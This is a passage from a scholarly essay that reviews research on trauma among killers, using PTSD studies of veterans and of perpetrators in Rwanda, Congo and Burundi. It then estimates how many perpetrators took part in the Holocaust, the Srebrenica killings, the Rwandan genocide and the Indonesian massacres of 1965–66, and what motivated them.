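Excluding the top row, where only six men had killed, men who had killed scored 13 to 21 points higher at every level of fighting. Those who had killed in light fighting scored worse than those who had not killed in heavy fighting. In a regression with both factors, killing predicted symptoms slightly better than the intensity of the fighting did. This is fairly strong evidence against the objection, but the men rated their fighting from memory on a crude four-step scale, and two men who both called it heavy may have been through very different things.

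MacNair also checked whether the men who had killed complained more in general than the men who had not. They were no more likely to report clumsiness, tremors or slowness, which are unrelated to PTSD, and scored the same on a test designed to detect exaggeration.

Causation could still run the other way. MacNair acknowledges that soldiers who already had PTSD may have been more likely to kill, since its symptoms include numbness and outbursts of rage.

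Later studies by Shira Maguen and colleagues, which Litz and colleagues summarise, also took account of how much combat the veterans had seen. Among Vietnam veterans, killing predicted PTSD symptoms, dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), trouble functioning in daily life and violent behaviour. Among Iraq veterans, it predicted PTSD symptoms, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems. The violent behaviour among Vietnam veterans shows that some who had killed were still able to hurt people.

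Soldiers are also in danger, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of killing. MacNair suggested studying people who harm others without being at risk. That description fits slaughterhouse workers, drone crews, and the men who carried out massacres.

### People who took part in atrocities

Estimates of post-traumatic stress among Rwandans who took part in the genocide vary widely. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder and Appetitive Aggression in Rwandan Genocide Perpetrators* (Schaal, Heim and Elbert, 2014) found PTSD in 5 percent of 200 perpetrators. An earlier study by Schaal and others found it in 13.5 percent of 269 prisoners, compared with 46.4 percent of a group of survivors. But *Recovery After Genocide* (Barnes-Ceeney, Gideon and colleagues, 2019) found that more than two-thirds of 302 men and women imprisoned for genocide had PTSD symptom scores above the usual cut-off for civilians.

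Part of the gap is probably due to method. A high score on a symptom questionnaire means someone may have PTSD, but many people with high scores don't meet all the criteria for a diagnosis. The prisoners in the later survey were also anxious, depressed and in failing health, which could have raised their scores whatever they had done in 1994. Still, 5 percent and two-thirds are so far apart that neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate of trauma among perpetrators of genocide.

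Ordinary murderers seem to have PTSD more often than the perpetrators Schaal studied. Craytor cites a 2020 meta-analysis that found PTSD in 42 percent of people who had committed homicide. This may be because the Rwandans killed alongside their neighbours and with the approval of the authorities, while most murderers face immediate condemnation. Craytor's own analysis of a 2016 survey of US prisoners found that those imprisoned for homicide were more likely to have been diagnosed with PTSD than those imprisoned for other violent crimes or for non-violent crimes. Imprisonment alone can't explain that difference, but some of the people who committed homicide may have had PTSD before they killed.

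Individual reactions to having killed vary. The criminologist Alette Smeulers collected many cases in a book on perpetrators of mass atrocities, which the historian Bart Nauta discusses in the essay *The Traumatized Perpetrator*. Nauta describes John Deegan, a South African police officer who executed someone in a fit of rage. Deegan was disgusted with himself, could not forgive himself, and developed PTSD, depression and suicidal thoughts. Varnado Simpson, one of the American soldiers who killed villagers at My Lai, also suffered after the massacre, but both men's remorse came too late to help their victims.

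Mohamed argues that the trauma people suffer from having killed is real and does not excuse the crime. Courts and scholars tend to acknowledge it only in killers they can also regard as victims, such as child soldiers or people who acted under threat. Mohamed considers trauma morally neutral and holds that a person can freely choose to kill and still be traumatised by it. If this is right, a killer's suffering afterwards does not show that he was reluctant at the time.

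### Does enjoying violence protect killers?

Some perpetrators find violence exciting or rewarding in itself, which psychologists call appetitive aggression. In *For the Love of Battle*, Elbert quotes a Rwandan killer who told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld, "The more we killed, the more we got the taste to go on." Elbert and colleagues at the University of Konstanz measure appetitive aggression on a scale from 0 to 60, using 15 questions that include whether it is exciting to make an opponent really suffer.

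One theory is that appetitive aggression may protect people from PTSD. In PTSD, the sight of blood or the sound of screaming can revive a network of frightening memories. A man who was thrilled when he killed may instead connect these sights and sounds with excitement, so they are less likely to frighten him later. The theory also predicts that this protection fails once someone has been through enough terrifying events.

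Two early studies fit the theory. *The thrill of being violent as an antidote to posttraumatic stress disorder* (Weierstall, Schaal and colleagues, 2011) found fewer trauma symptoms among imprisoned Rwandans with a greater appetite for violence. *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms* (Weierstall, Schalinski and colleagues, 2012) compared 42 young Ugandan men who had been abducted as children by the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, with 41 who had not been child soldiers. Men who found violence more appealing had fewer symptoms, especially in the abducted group, although the link was weaker in men who had experienced more types of trauma. But only three of the 83 men had PTSD, so the study is mainly about mild symptoms, and half of the abducted group had spent three months or less with the rebels.

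The results from the Democratic Republic of the Congo fit less well. In *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity*, Hecker, Hermenau and colleagues (2013) studied 105 men who had volunteered for armed groups and found no protective effect in the sample as a whole. They found one only after leaving out the nine men with the most severe PTSD symptoms, a step they had planned because the theory predicts that protection fails in the worst cases. But this also removed some of the men most likely to count against the theory, so the result supports it only weakly.

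A related study, *Does Perpetrating Violence Damage Mental Health?* by Hecker, Hermenau and colleagues, suggests that it matters more whether a man chose to fight. It compared the volunteers with 97 men who said armed groups had forced them to join. Among the forced recruits, those who had committed more kinds of violence had worse PTSD symptoms. The study found no such link among the volunteers, although they had committed more kinds of violence and enjoyed it more. The men themselves reported how they were recruited, and a man distressed by what he did has a reason to remember that he had no choice. If the finding is right, however, psychological injury is less of a limit on leaders who can find enough volunteers.

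Other studies found that committing violence had little or no connection with PTSD. Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015), in *Combat high or traumatic stress*, interviewed 213 Congolese fighters who were leaving armed groups. In the subset they analysed for this question, the number of kinds of violence a man had committed predicted his appetite for violence but not his PTSD symptoms. Köbach, Nandi and colleagues (2015), in *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*, found much the same among 367 former fighters in Burundi.

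The studies measured different things, which may be why these results seem to contradict MacNair's. MacNair compared men who had killed with men who had not, but 93 percent of the Congolese fighters in that analysis had killed someone, so there were very few non-killers to compare them with. The African studies also counted kinds of violence rather than numbers of victims, so a man who had killed once scored the same for killing as a man who had killed fifty times. Elbert co-authored all these African studies of appetitive aggression, so it would be useful for an unconnected team to repeat them.

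The link between committing violence and enjoying it is more consistent. People may come to enjoy violence with practice, or those who already enjoy it may do more of it. Either way, the people who mind violence most are often not the ones who do the most harm, so leaders may lose their least useful killers first.

### Whom the researchers could reach

These surveys leave out everyone who died before researchers arrived. According to Craytor, having committed homicide is one of the stronger risk factors for suicide in prison, so some of those who died were probably among the worst affected. The surveys may therefore understate how much killing harms killers.

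Prison can bias the results in the opposite direction. Biljana Plavšić, a Bosnian Serb politician and former professor convicted of war crimes, found prison traumatic and complained that her fellow inmates "had never read a single book". Her distress seems to have come from her loss of status rather than her crimes. If a questionnaire counts symptoms without establishing their cause, researchers could mistake such distress for trauma from killing.

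The evidence also depends on who will talk and how honestly. Nobody whom the researchers approached in the Congolese studies refused to take part, but these studies covered only men who had left their armed groups or were leaving, and so left out those who were content to go on fighting. MacNair notes that some veterans may have denied killing because the memory was too painful, while others may have exaggerated their part in the fighting to seem braver.

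### Injury while the killing was still going on

To show that psychological injury limited atrocity, researchers would need to know how many people became unable to continue while their leaders still wanted them to kill. No study appears to have counted them, either among the German shooters or in later conflicts. MacNair had to rely on what veterans reported about a decade after the war, and called for studies that collect data during soldiers' tours of duty.

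The delay is a serious problem because the injury may be mildest while a soldier is still serving. Litz and colleagues argue that training, comrades, leaders and the soldier's role help him accept what he has done. If they are right, much of the harm may appear only after the army no longer needs him, when he goes home and has to make sense of what he did among people who were not there.

Many massacres also end too quickly for PTSD to limit the killing. Doctors diagnose it only if symptoms have lasted more than a month, but the shooting at Babyn Yar took two days, and the killers in the simple model's starting case finish in about 23 days. A man could break down within a month, but surveys of PTSD years later would not show whether he did.

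Some of the evidence gathered closest to the time of service comes from Köbach, Schaal and Elbert's interviews with Congolese fighters. About a third of the fighters had PTSD. The questions covered the previous month, when many of them had probably still belonged to an armed group. Some may have left because of their symptoms, but on average they had already served for more than four years. PTSD was more common when the conflict was more intense, affecting 44 percent of the men who left during a period of heavy fighting and 24 percent of those who left during a calmer one.

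*Predictors of posttraumatic stress and appetitive aggression in active soldiers* (Nandi, Crombach and colleagues, 2015) compared 556 serving soldiers in Burundi with 392 former fighters, several years after the civil war had ended in 2005. On a PTSD scale from 0 to 51, the soldiers averaged 3.0 and the former fighters 13.6. The former fighters had been through more traumatic experiences and had committed more kinds of violence, but their symptoms were still worse after the researchers adjusted for traumatic experiences and childhood maltreatment. Nandi and colleagues suspect that men with PTSD had preferred to leave the army, while healthier men stayed.

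This is indirect evidence that trauma can cause an army to lose some of its men. But the soldiers had good reason to hide their symptoms, because they were about to deploy to Somalia and some of the interviewers were army psychologists. The army and the rebels also began to demobilise only after the peace agreement, so the comparison can't show whether traumatised men had stopped fighting during the war. The soldiers who remained had a greater appetite for violence than former fighters with similar histories, so if men with PTSD tend to leave, an army may become smaller but more willing to kill.

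Litz and colleagues cite a 2007 survey of American soldiers deployed in Iraq, in which 5 percent admitted mistreating civilians and 31 percent said they had insulted or cursed at them. Over the first ten months, unethical behaviour was more common among soldiers who had been deployed longer. This suggests that months of strain can make soldiers treat civilians worse. But these soldiers were supposed to treat civilians properly, so the survey can't show how long men would keep killing civilians under orders.

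## How few people large killing operations needed

An army that loses its most troubled men can still carry out a massacre if the killing requires only a few people. Einsatzgruppe D killed roughly 200 people for each of its men in a year, according to figures from Otto Ohlendorf's *Affidavit concerning the organization of the Einsatzgruppen* (1945). Wartime reports support the death toll. Browning's *Evidence for the Implementation of the Final Solution* cites one stating that the unit had shot 91,678 people by 8 April 1942.

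The number of men is less reliable as a count of killers. It included drivers and clerks, but Ohlendorf told the Nuremberg tribunal that it left out local people who had joined as assistants (transcript on the history site PHDN, 1946). The ratio of victims to perpetrators depends heavily on such choices, so the table shows who is counted in each row.

| Operation | People included | Perpetrators | Victims | Duration | Victims per perpetrator |
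|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einsatzgruppe D, 1941–42 | Its own staff, without local helpers | 400–500 | 90,000 | 1 year | 180–225 |
| All four Einsatzgruppen, 1941–42 | Their own staff, though other forces helped | 3,000 | Over 500,000 | 9 months | About 170 |
| Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, 1942–43 | German staff at any one time | 60–90 | 1.5 million | 20 months | 17,000–25,000 |
| The same three camps | German staff and auxiliary guards | 240–450 | 1.5 million | 20 months | 3,300–6,300 |
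| Erntefest, 1943 | SS men and police sent to the camps | 2,000–3,000 | 42,000 | 2 days | 14–21 |
| Kalinin, 1940 | Vasily Blokhin's execution team | About 30 | 6,300 | About 6 weeks | About 210 |
| Branjevo farm, 1995 | The first squad of shooters | 8 | 650–1,200 | 6 hours | 80–150 |

These are averages, so they don't show how many people would have lived if one perpetrator had refused. The earlier cases of refusal suggest that often no one would have.

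The Operation Reinhard camps, which killed with gas, had by far the highest ratio of victims to staff. Arad, in *Operation Reinhard*, gives 20 to 30 SS men and 60 to 120 auxiliary guards for each camp, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Operation Reinhard (Einsatz Reinhard)* puts the total number of Jewish victims at about 1.5 million. The SS also forced 600 to 1,000 Jewish prisoners in each camp to remove and burn the bodies and sort the victims' belongings. In the early months, the SS murdered these prisoners after a few days or weeks. Without their labour, the camps would have needed several times as many staff.

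The Erntefest shootings needed far more men for each victim because so many people were killed in two days. The museum counts more than 2,000 shooters, and the Jewish Museum in Prague's *Operations Reinhard and Erntefest* gives a figure of almost 3,000 SS men and police.

### One massacre counted step by step

In his report of December 1941, translated in The Holocaust History Project's *The Jaeger Report* (1998), Karl Jäger, the commander of Einsatzkommando 3, describes how his men and local helpers killed 3,208 people at Rokiškis in Lithuania. They had to march the victims 4.5 kilometres to the pits and wanted to finish within 24 hours. More than 60 of the 80 Lithuanian partisans available escorted the columns or stood in the cordon.

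That left fewer than 20 partisans to do the shooting with Jäger's own men. According to the Florida Center for Instructional Technology's *The Jager Report*, his raiding squad consisted of an officer named Hamann and eight to ten others. If the whole squad took part, there were about 30 shooters, who killed an average of 107 people each. Including the 60 escorts and cordon guards brings the number of perpetrators to about 90 and lowers the average to 36. If another ten people drove vehicles, dug pits or handled the arrangements in local offices, the average falls to 32. The figure of ten is a guess, because Jäger did not count these people.

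In this case the supporting staff outnumbered the shooters by more than two to one. Jäger also wrote that the partisans who did the shooting had to be "constantly replaced", so some men probably did both jobs.

Job titles don't reliably show who took part in shootings. A staff list for Einsatzgruppe A, read out by a prosecutor at Nuremberg and reproduced in PHDN (1945), has 990 people, including 172 drivers and 51 interpreters. But Kiebach, a teleprinter engineer, joined the firing squad at Rovno. Jäger reported that all his leaders and men in Kaunas had taken an active part in the large shootings, except one official who was ill.

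The victims at Rokiškis walked, so the killers needed no railway staff, but the Reinhard camps needed many, as well as police to clear the ghettos and officials to schedule the trains. If 10,000 such people took part (a figure chosen only for illustration), counting them as perpetrators would lower the ratio for the three camps from at least 3,300 victims per perpetrator to about 145. All 10,000 would qualify if their help was a material part of the killing, though most would never have seen anyone die.

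Jäger called the killing "primarily a question of organization", and the killing rates support this. Einsatzgruppe D killed an average of one person per man every two days. The eight shooters at Branjevo may have killed one person each every two or three minutes. At that pace, 100 men could have shot Einsatzgruppe D's 90,000 victims in six days of six hours, if others had brought the victims to them. Most of the unit's year must have gone on travelling, finding people and assembling them. The weather could also matter more than the supply of shooters. Browning quotes an SS official in Minsk who explained in the winter of 1941–42 that the Germans could not yet kill all the Jews there, because the ground was too frozen to dig graves and they still needed workers. He promised large-scale shootings in the spring.

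### The executioners at Kalinin and Branjevo

In April and May 1940 the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners at several sites. Vasily Blokhin, its chief executioner, travelled from Moscow to Kalinin (now Tver), where the NKVD killed about 6,300 of them, many of them policemen. Dmitry Tokarev, who had headed the local NKVD, described the procedure to Soviet investigators in 1991. Guards checked each man's name, handcuffed him and led him to a soundproofed cell, where someone shot him in the back of the head. Trucks then took the bodies to a burial site, where an excavator had dug the graves.

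Tokarev remembered about 30 people taking part, including drivers and guards, so Blokhin's own total is uncertain, though popular accounts sometimes say he shot nearly all the prisoners himself. The length of the night limited how many they could kill. The first night's group of about 300 was too large to finish before daylight, so the NKVD cut later groups to about 250. Tokarev also said that several of the killers later took their own lives, but this was after the prisoners were dead.

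The killings at Branjevo farm followed the Bosnian Serb army's capture of Srebrenica in July 1995. One of the shooters, Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old who had trained as a locksmith, later confessed. Zona neodgovornosti's *10th Sabotage Detachment*, a profile of his unit, describes how buses brought prisoners to the farm on 16 July and military police lined them up in groups of ten. Eight men from the detachment began shooting at about ten in the morning, and the killing lasted until four.

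The profile puts the toll at about 1,200. Erdemović estimated 1,000 to 1,200, according to Detektor's *Six Hour Shooting on Branjevo* (2013), but Franc Kos, another member of the squad, estimated about 650. Detektor's *Rumours Saying that Branjevo Killer Was Paid in Gold* (2013) reports that when a defence lawyer confronted Erdemović with the lower figure, he said that Kos might be right and that he did not want to know.

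The squad of eight also had help with the shooting. At about one o'clock, eight soldiers from the Bratunac Brigade arrived, beat the prisoners and took over the killing while the first squad watched. If 16 men killed 1,200 people, the average was 75 each. That is close to Erdemović's estimate of 70 for himself in the *Sentencing Judgement* (1998) of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, though prosecutors thought he might have killed as many as 100. Detektor's *Pelemis and Peric* (2011) mentions another 30 soldiers sent by their commander to guard the prisoners beforehand. Including them lowers the average to 26 victims per man involved, without counting the military police and the bus drivers.

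Two of the shooters insisted that the drivers kill someone too, so that the drivers could not testify. This is clearer evidence of a deliberate attempt to implicate people than the Brazilian soldier's story about the pistol.

Erdemović said that he objected at the start, and that the squad's leader told him to line up with the prisoners if he felt sorry for them. The tribunal accepted that he killed under threat of death. When Marko Boškić refused the day before, the detachment's commander pointed a gun at his forehead. Both men took part. After the last bus, an officer asked the squad to kill about 500 more prisoners in a hall at Pilica. They refused, and soldiers from the Bratunac Brigade killed the prisoners instead.

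In *How They Are Implemented*, Goldhagen (2009) argues that leaders cannot rely mainly on coercion, because a regime that forced huge numbers of armed men to do what they thought evil would probably destroy itself. This is persuasive for whole campaigns, which are his subject. But eight frightened men on a farm pose no such danger to a regime, so a small killing squad is easier to coerce as well as easier to replace.

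### How many people took part in the Holocaust

The shootings involved many more people than the few thousand men of the Einsatzgruppen. Holocaust Denial on Trial attributes about 707,000 deaths by December 1942 to the four groups, and another 445,000 to the separate forces of the regional SS and police leaders. Others also took part in the killings attributed to the groups. Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Introduction* says the groups organised hundreds of thousands of local volunteers into units that assisted them, though not all of these volunteers killed.

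Estimates of how many people took part in the Holocaust depend on who is counted. Goldhagen suggests that half a million Germans may have taken part in annihilating the Jews, along with many thousands of people from other countries. He counts anyone who knowingly made a tangible contribution, including people who identified victims, guarded them or supplied the killers. He thinks the number probably reaches many millions if it includes everyone who helped to run or profited from the regime's camps and slave labour, but that total also covers crimes against other peoples. The National WWII Museum's *Otto Ohlendorf, Einsatzgruppe D, and the ‘Holocaust by Bullets’* quotes the historian Michael Geyer, who puts a narrower group, the "ideological fighters" who killed without needing commands, at more than 100,000.

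About six million Jews were killed, so Goldhagen's estimate of half a million German perpetrators implies 12 deaths for each perpetrator, and Geyer's implies up to 60. Both figures are rough, but even half a million people were only about 0.6 percent of Germany's wartime population of some 80 million.

### Mueller's argument about thugs

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Banality of "Ethnic War"* (2000) that small groups played a central role in the wars in Croatia and Bosnia, which were not fights between whole peoples. Many Serbian reservists avoided the call-up or deserted, so politicians turned to criminals, football hooligans and other opportunists. Small bands of these men robbed, expelled and killed civilians, while most people tried to stay out of it. In one of his examples, Milan Lukić and a gang of about fifteen terrorised the Bosnian town of Višegrad in 1992.

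If Mueller is right, ordinary men's reluctance to fight was widespread and mattered, but it mainly changed who did the killing. He also drew the hopeful conclusion that a disciplined force could stop the bands that did the killing, because they were few and mostly interested in easy victims.

The main objection is that the bands depended on states. The Yugoslav army had taken Višegrad before Lukić's gang committed its worst crimes there, and Serb authorities controlled the town during the killings. Srebrenica fits Mueller's account even less well. The men who killed at Branjevo belonged to an elite unit under the Bosnian Serb army's main staff, which soldiers joined on two-year contracts. The unit included several Croats, a Slovene and a Muslim, and Erdemović had served in other armies during the war, which supports Mueller's doubts about ethnic hatred as a motive. But the men killed as soldiers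 under orders, and the army supplied the guards and escorts.

Goldhagen disputes the idea that the perpetrators were few. He says more than 17,000 Serbs served in the institutions that murdered and expelled Srebrenica's Muslims. The ICTY found that more than 7,000 people were never seen again, so on his count there were more than two perpetrators for every victim. But at Branjevo there were between 40 and 75 victims for every shooter. Goldhagen's total must include many people who never fired at a prisoner but enabled a few shooters to kill so many. Mueller's thesis therefore describes the men who did much of the direct killing better than it describes everyone they relied on.

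### What the few needed from everyone else

Suppose a leader needs 3,000 killers and can recruit from ten million men. If only one man in a hundred is willing, there are 100,000 candidates. If half of those change their minds, 50,000 remain. Average reluctance could rise a great deal before this leader ran short, so his ability to find willing men, arm them and get them to the victims matters more. The Germans often didn't search for willing men. Goldhagen remarks that the regime staffed its killing units casually, choosing many men almost at random.

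A regime with so many potential replacements can also be lenient. Three months into the killing, Martin Mundschütz wrote to his SS commander that his "nerves snapped" and that he fled into doorways to hide his tears. The commander sent him home and passed on a doctor's advice that he go to an SS sanatorium. When Mundschütz later applied to join the SS, it did not hold his refusal to kill against him.

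Small killing squads, however, could do little without many helpers. Jäger credited Hamann with understanding how important the cooperation of the partisans and the civilian offices was. Without the partisans at Rokiškis, Hamann's handful of men could hardly have marched 3,208 people to the pits in a day. But people who only help seem less likely to refuse. Nearly all of Milgram's participants, for example, continued to the end when someone else gave the shocks. So the helpers, whose refusal might have done the most to stop a massacre, may also have been the least troubled by their part in it.

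Institutions that the killers depended on sometimes restrained them. Jäger wanted to shoot the last 34,500 Jewish workers and family members in Lithuania, but the German civil administration and the army objected because they wanted the labour, and he was ordered not to. The Germans murdered most of these people later, but the objection still achieved more, at least for a time, than any refusal by a shooter in Jäger's unit is known to have done.

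A year later, similar objections failed in Brest-Litovsk, where both the local SS and police commander and the civil commissioner warned that killing the town's Jews would remove badly needed workers. On 15 and 16 October 1942 the Germans shot all 20,000, including 9,000 workers.

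## Mass participation in the Rwandan genocide and elsewhere

In Rwanda, crowds of farmers went out to kill their neighbours, whereas the shooting at Branjevo began with eight men. If hundreds of thousands of ordinary Rwandans joined in, it is hard to believe that the organisers were short of killers. The strength of this argument depends on how many people took part and what they did.

Early estimates of the number of perpetrators ranged from 25,000 to three million. Rwandan officials gave the higher figure to the political scientist Scott Straus, though it exceeds the adult Hutu population recorded in the 1991 census.

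### Straus's estimate

In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, Straus (2004) counts as a perpetrator anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian. This includes someone who went along with the group but struck nobody, but not someone who only looted.

In 2002 Straus interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons. He chose most of them at random. All had pleaded guilty and been sentenced, so they had less reason to lie than men awaiting trial. He asked how many people had taken part in their attack and how many cellules the attackers came from. A cellule was the smallest administrative unit, and Rwanda had about 6,300. He divided each prisoner's first number by the second, and the average was 22 attackers per cellule.

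Straus excluded 11 communes (the next large unit up) that were held by the Tutsi-led rebels or lay in a demilitarised zone, and one government-controlled commune where no genocide took place. That left 133 communes with about 44 cellules each, or 5,852 in total. He then made three adjustments.

| Step | Calculation | Perpetrators so far |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians in a single attack | 22 × 5,852 | 128,744 |
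| Allow for different people joining different attacks | 30 to 35 × 5,852 | 175,560–204,820 |
| Add soldiers and militiamen from outside | + 10,000 | 185,560–214,820 |
| Use 15 to 20 per cellule in 11 communes with few Tutsi or an early rebel victory | − 7,260 | 178,300–207,560 |

He rounded the result to between 175,000 and 210,000 people. That is 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54, if nearly all the perpetrators were men of that age.

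The weakest step is the increase from 22 people per cellule to 30 or 35, which Straus calls his best estimate because he knew no systematic way to calculate it. This increase accounts for between a quarter and a third of the final total. The figure of 22 may also be too high, because a random sample of attackers over-represents large groups. If one cellule sent 40 men and another sent ten, a random sample would tend to include four times as many men from the larger group. The average group size they reported would be about 34, although the two groups averaged 25 men.

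Straus checked his result against the number of genocide suspects in prison, about 110,000. Courts had acquitted about 19 percent of those tried so far. If that rate held, some 89,000 of the prisoners were guilty. He assumed that about as many perpetrators again were dead, abroad or at large. Including them gives a total near the bottom of his range, though their number is another guess.

### What the community courts found

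Rwanda later tried most suspects in gacaca courts, where community members judged their neighbours. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) matched records from about 1.6 million trials to count the individuals convicted. It estimates that between 229,069 and 234,155 people were guilty of violence, about a tenth more than the top of Straus's range. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement makes a total of roughly 200,000 fairly credible. The courts could still have convicted innocent people and missed guilty ones, especially those who had died or fled.

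Including people guilty only of property crimes raises the total to between 847,233 and 888,307. Nearly three-quarters of these participants were found guilty only of stealing or destroying property. Using the larger total as a count of violent perpetrators therefore gives a figure almost four times too high.

Two other estimates of violent participation are about twice as high as the one from the gacaca analysis. Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) counted prosecutions rather than convictions, with about 77,000 for organised violence and 432,000 for other violence. Acquittals probably explain only part of the difference, because more than 400,000 people would remain even if the gacaca courts had acquitted 19 percent. Some people may also have been counted more than once.

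The political scientist Omar McDoom puts the number of participants at 423,000. In LSE's *Social networks and close quarters* (2021), an interview about his research, he says that one in four Hutu men organised or committed at least one act of violence. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues say that earlier estimates, including his, relied on less complete and less precise gacaca data. This is a plausible reason for the gap, but it doesn't show how much comes from double counting and how much from a different view of who took part.

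Even on McDoom's higher estimate, three in four Hutu men committed no violence, but they were not necessarily reluctant. Some may have stayed out of it because nobody came to fetch them. McDoom found that people who lived within 300 metres of a killer were more likely to take part, and that killers had larger social networks than other people.

### A minority did much of the killing

The prisoners Straus interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. He used this figure to illustrate how unevenly the killing may have been shared. Suppose there were 200,000 perpetrators, of whom 180,000 were ordinary civilians and 20,000 were soldiers, militiamen or exceptionally eager killers. At 0.7 victims each, the civilians would have killed 126,000 people. If 500,000 people died, the other 20,000 perpetrators would have killed 374,000, or about 19 each. A tenth of the perpetrators would then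 have done 75 percent of the killing.

The assumed death toll is reasonable, since *Contested Counting* (McDoom 2020) estimates that between 491,000 and 522,000 Tutsi were killed. The average of 0.7 killings per civilian is much less certain because it depends on killers' own accounts of how many people they killed. If the civilians killed twice as many as they admitted, their share of the deaths rises to half, but the eager minority would still have killed about 12 people each, nearly nine times the civilian average. The split between 180,000 and 20,000 is also an assumption, so the calculation shows only that the killing was probably heavily concentrated.

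The gacaca records appear to show much less concentration, with 11 percent of people accounting for 25 percent of violent crimes. But these records count crimes rather than deaths. A court might convict ten men of one violent crime each, where one killed 40 people by throwing grenades into a church and the others killed one person each. The man with the grenades would account for 10 percent of the crimes and 82 percent of the killings. Conversely, when a group kills a single victim, one death can produce many convictions. The worst killers were also more likely to have fled, died or faced trial elsewhere. The court figure therefore neither contradicts nor confirms Straus's illustration.

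One attack shows how so many people could take part while few killed. In *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers*, McDoom (2005) quotes a confessed killer from Shyanda, in southern Rwanda, who joined a group of 20 to 30 people while walking home drunk from a bar. About ten carried machetes, but only about four used them. The others watched and shouted, and the group killed eight people. The man said he had thrown a stone at one victim and a neighbour had finished the killing. More than 100 villagers helped bury the bodies the next day.

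### Orders, fear and loot

McDoom compared two communities in the north of Rwanda with two in the south, and surveyed prisoners and other residents across both regions. He argues that ordinary people joined in large numbers only after local officials whose authority they still recognised had committed themselves to the killing. After that, people joined mainly for other reasons. A witness in Maraba, a southern community, said that people were forced to go in the first days but later went voluntarily because they could get property. More people joined an attack if the victim was rich.

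The survey answers show how hard it is to measure coercion. When asked why they had joined night patrols or manned roadblocks, 57 percent of respondents cited the law or an obligation, and 20 percent cited threats to themselves or their families. When asked why other people joined attack groups, they most often cited loot (40 percent), and only 19 percent mentioned the law. People seem to judge their own motives more kindly than their neighbours'. But the questions also concerned different activities, and a man who was obliged to patrol might still have chosen to loot.

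Threats were common, but it is less clear how often anyone carried them out. McDoom found that the penalty for staying away was usually a fine or the loss of property, and he found no case of anyone being killed for refusing to take part or for hiding Tutsi. One man interviewed for Caspar's *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide* (2024), however, said that both his brothers had died because they refused to join attacks. Another interviewee, who maintained that he was innocent, said he had paid 21,000 Rwandan francs to stay at home. Killers did murder Hutu who opposed the genocide, so McDoom's finding cannot hold for the whole country. Men could also fear being killed for refusing without having seen it happen to anyone else.

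Caspar's team interviewed 55 convicted men in 2021 and analysed the answers of 49, excluding five who claimed innocence and one who was always drunk. Thirty-three said they had acted because the "bad government" told them to, and ten said that someone had forced them. Only two gave ethnicity as their reason. After 27 years, a genocide conviction and years of official teaching about national unity, few people would volunteer that they had killed out of hatred. The men may therefore have emphasised orders partly because it was safer to do so, and not only because that was how they felt during the genocide.

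They varied more in what they remembered feeling. Fourteen said they had been afraid, eight had been troubled by what was happening, and seven remembered no emotion. One of those seven said that once a man started killing, "it would become your full-time job". His description fits habituation, which McDoom lists among the motives for taking part, but he could also have felt nothing from the first day.

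### Who tired of killing, and who stopped

The journalist Jean Hatzfeld interviewed ten imprisoned friends from the hills around Nyamata for *Machete Season*, published in French in 2003. Killers there murdered about 50,000 of some 59,000 Tutsi in five weeks, many of them in the marshes where they hid. The men went out in the morning to search the papyrus and came home in the afternoon to loot and feast. In a passage that Yanagizawa-Drott reproduces, one of them called the killing "draining and often disgusting", but also more productive than growing crops. Another told Hatzfeld it was less wearisome than farming, because nobody punished them for sitting in the shade to talk.

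The ten men Hatzfeld interviewed evidently got tired, and their leaders let them rest. With so many people searching, the hunt did not depend on any one of them working hard all day. The ten were friends from the same area who had agreed to talk, so they may not have been typical. But the number of dead around Nyamata shows that fatigue did little to protect the people in the marshes.

Caspar asked the Rwandans what had made them stop. Thirty-three said that only the arrival of the rebel army could have made them stop. Eighteen said that they had stopped by themselves at some point, and some men gave both answers. Of the 18, seven had realised that what they were doing was wrong, three had felt sad, and four credited God.

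In this small sample, only one perpetrator mentioned fatigue. He had described killing as a full-time job without emotions, and said he got tired from going "from here to there". Another said he stopped because the remaining Tutsi lived too far away. Caspar concludes that both would have continued if the distances had been shorter.

The count of men who stopped for moral reasons may be too high. One man described realising that he had done wrong and then pleading guilty in prison, which does not establish that he stopped during the genocide. Caspar also did not investigate whether anyone survived because one of these men stayed at home.

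Her interviews in Cambodia are even less informative about killing. All 60 people denied hurting anyone under the Khmer Rouge, including ten who had been soldiers or had taken prisoners to the killing fields. Of the 35 who said what could have made them stop serving the regime, 34 named the Vietnamese invasion. Many said they would have died if they had disobeyed, which is believable. But people who admit to no violence can't say whether they grew tired of it. The anthropologist Alexander Hinton had a similar problem with a former guard at the S-21 prison, who eventually admitted to killing one or two people, though others said he had killed at least 400.

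### Indonesia in 1965 and 1966

Large numbers of civilians also took part in the massacres that followed a failed coup in Indonesia. On 1 October 1965, a group of officers abducted and killed six generals. The army blamed the Indonesian Communist Party, which had about three million members. Over the next six months, soldiers and civilians killed people they associated with the left.

The number of dead is very uncertain. A government commission reported about 78,000 deaths while the killing continued, but one of its members privately thought the true figure was several times higher. A later survey for the army gave a million. Most historians settle on about 500,000. Nobody has estimated the number of perpetrators in a way comparable to Straus's, so the share of Indonesian men who took part is unknown.

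In much of the killing, soldiers drew up lists, arrested people and supplied trucks, then handed the prisoners to civilian militias, who killed them at night with knives and swords. In East Java many of the killers belonged to the youth wing of a Muslim organisation, and in Bali many belonged to a militia of the Indonesian Nationalist Party. Some villagers joined to prove that they were not communists themselves.

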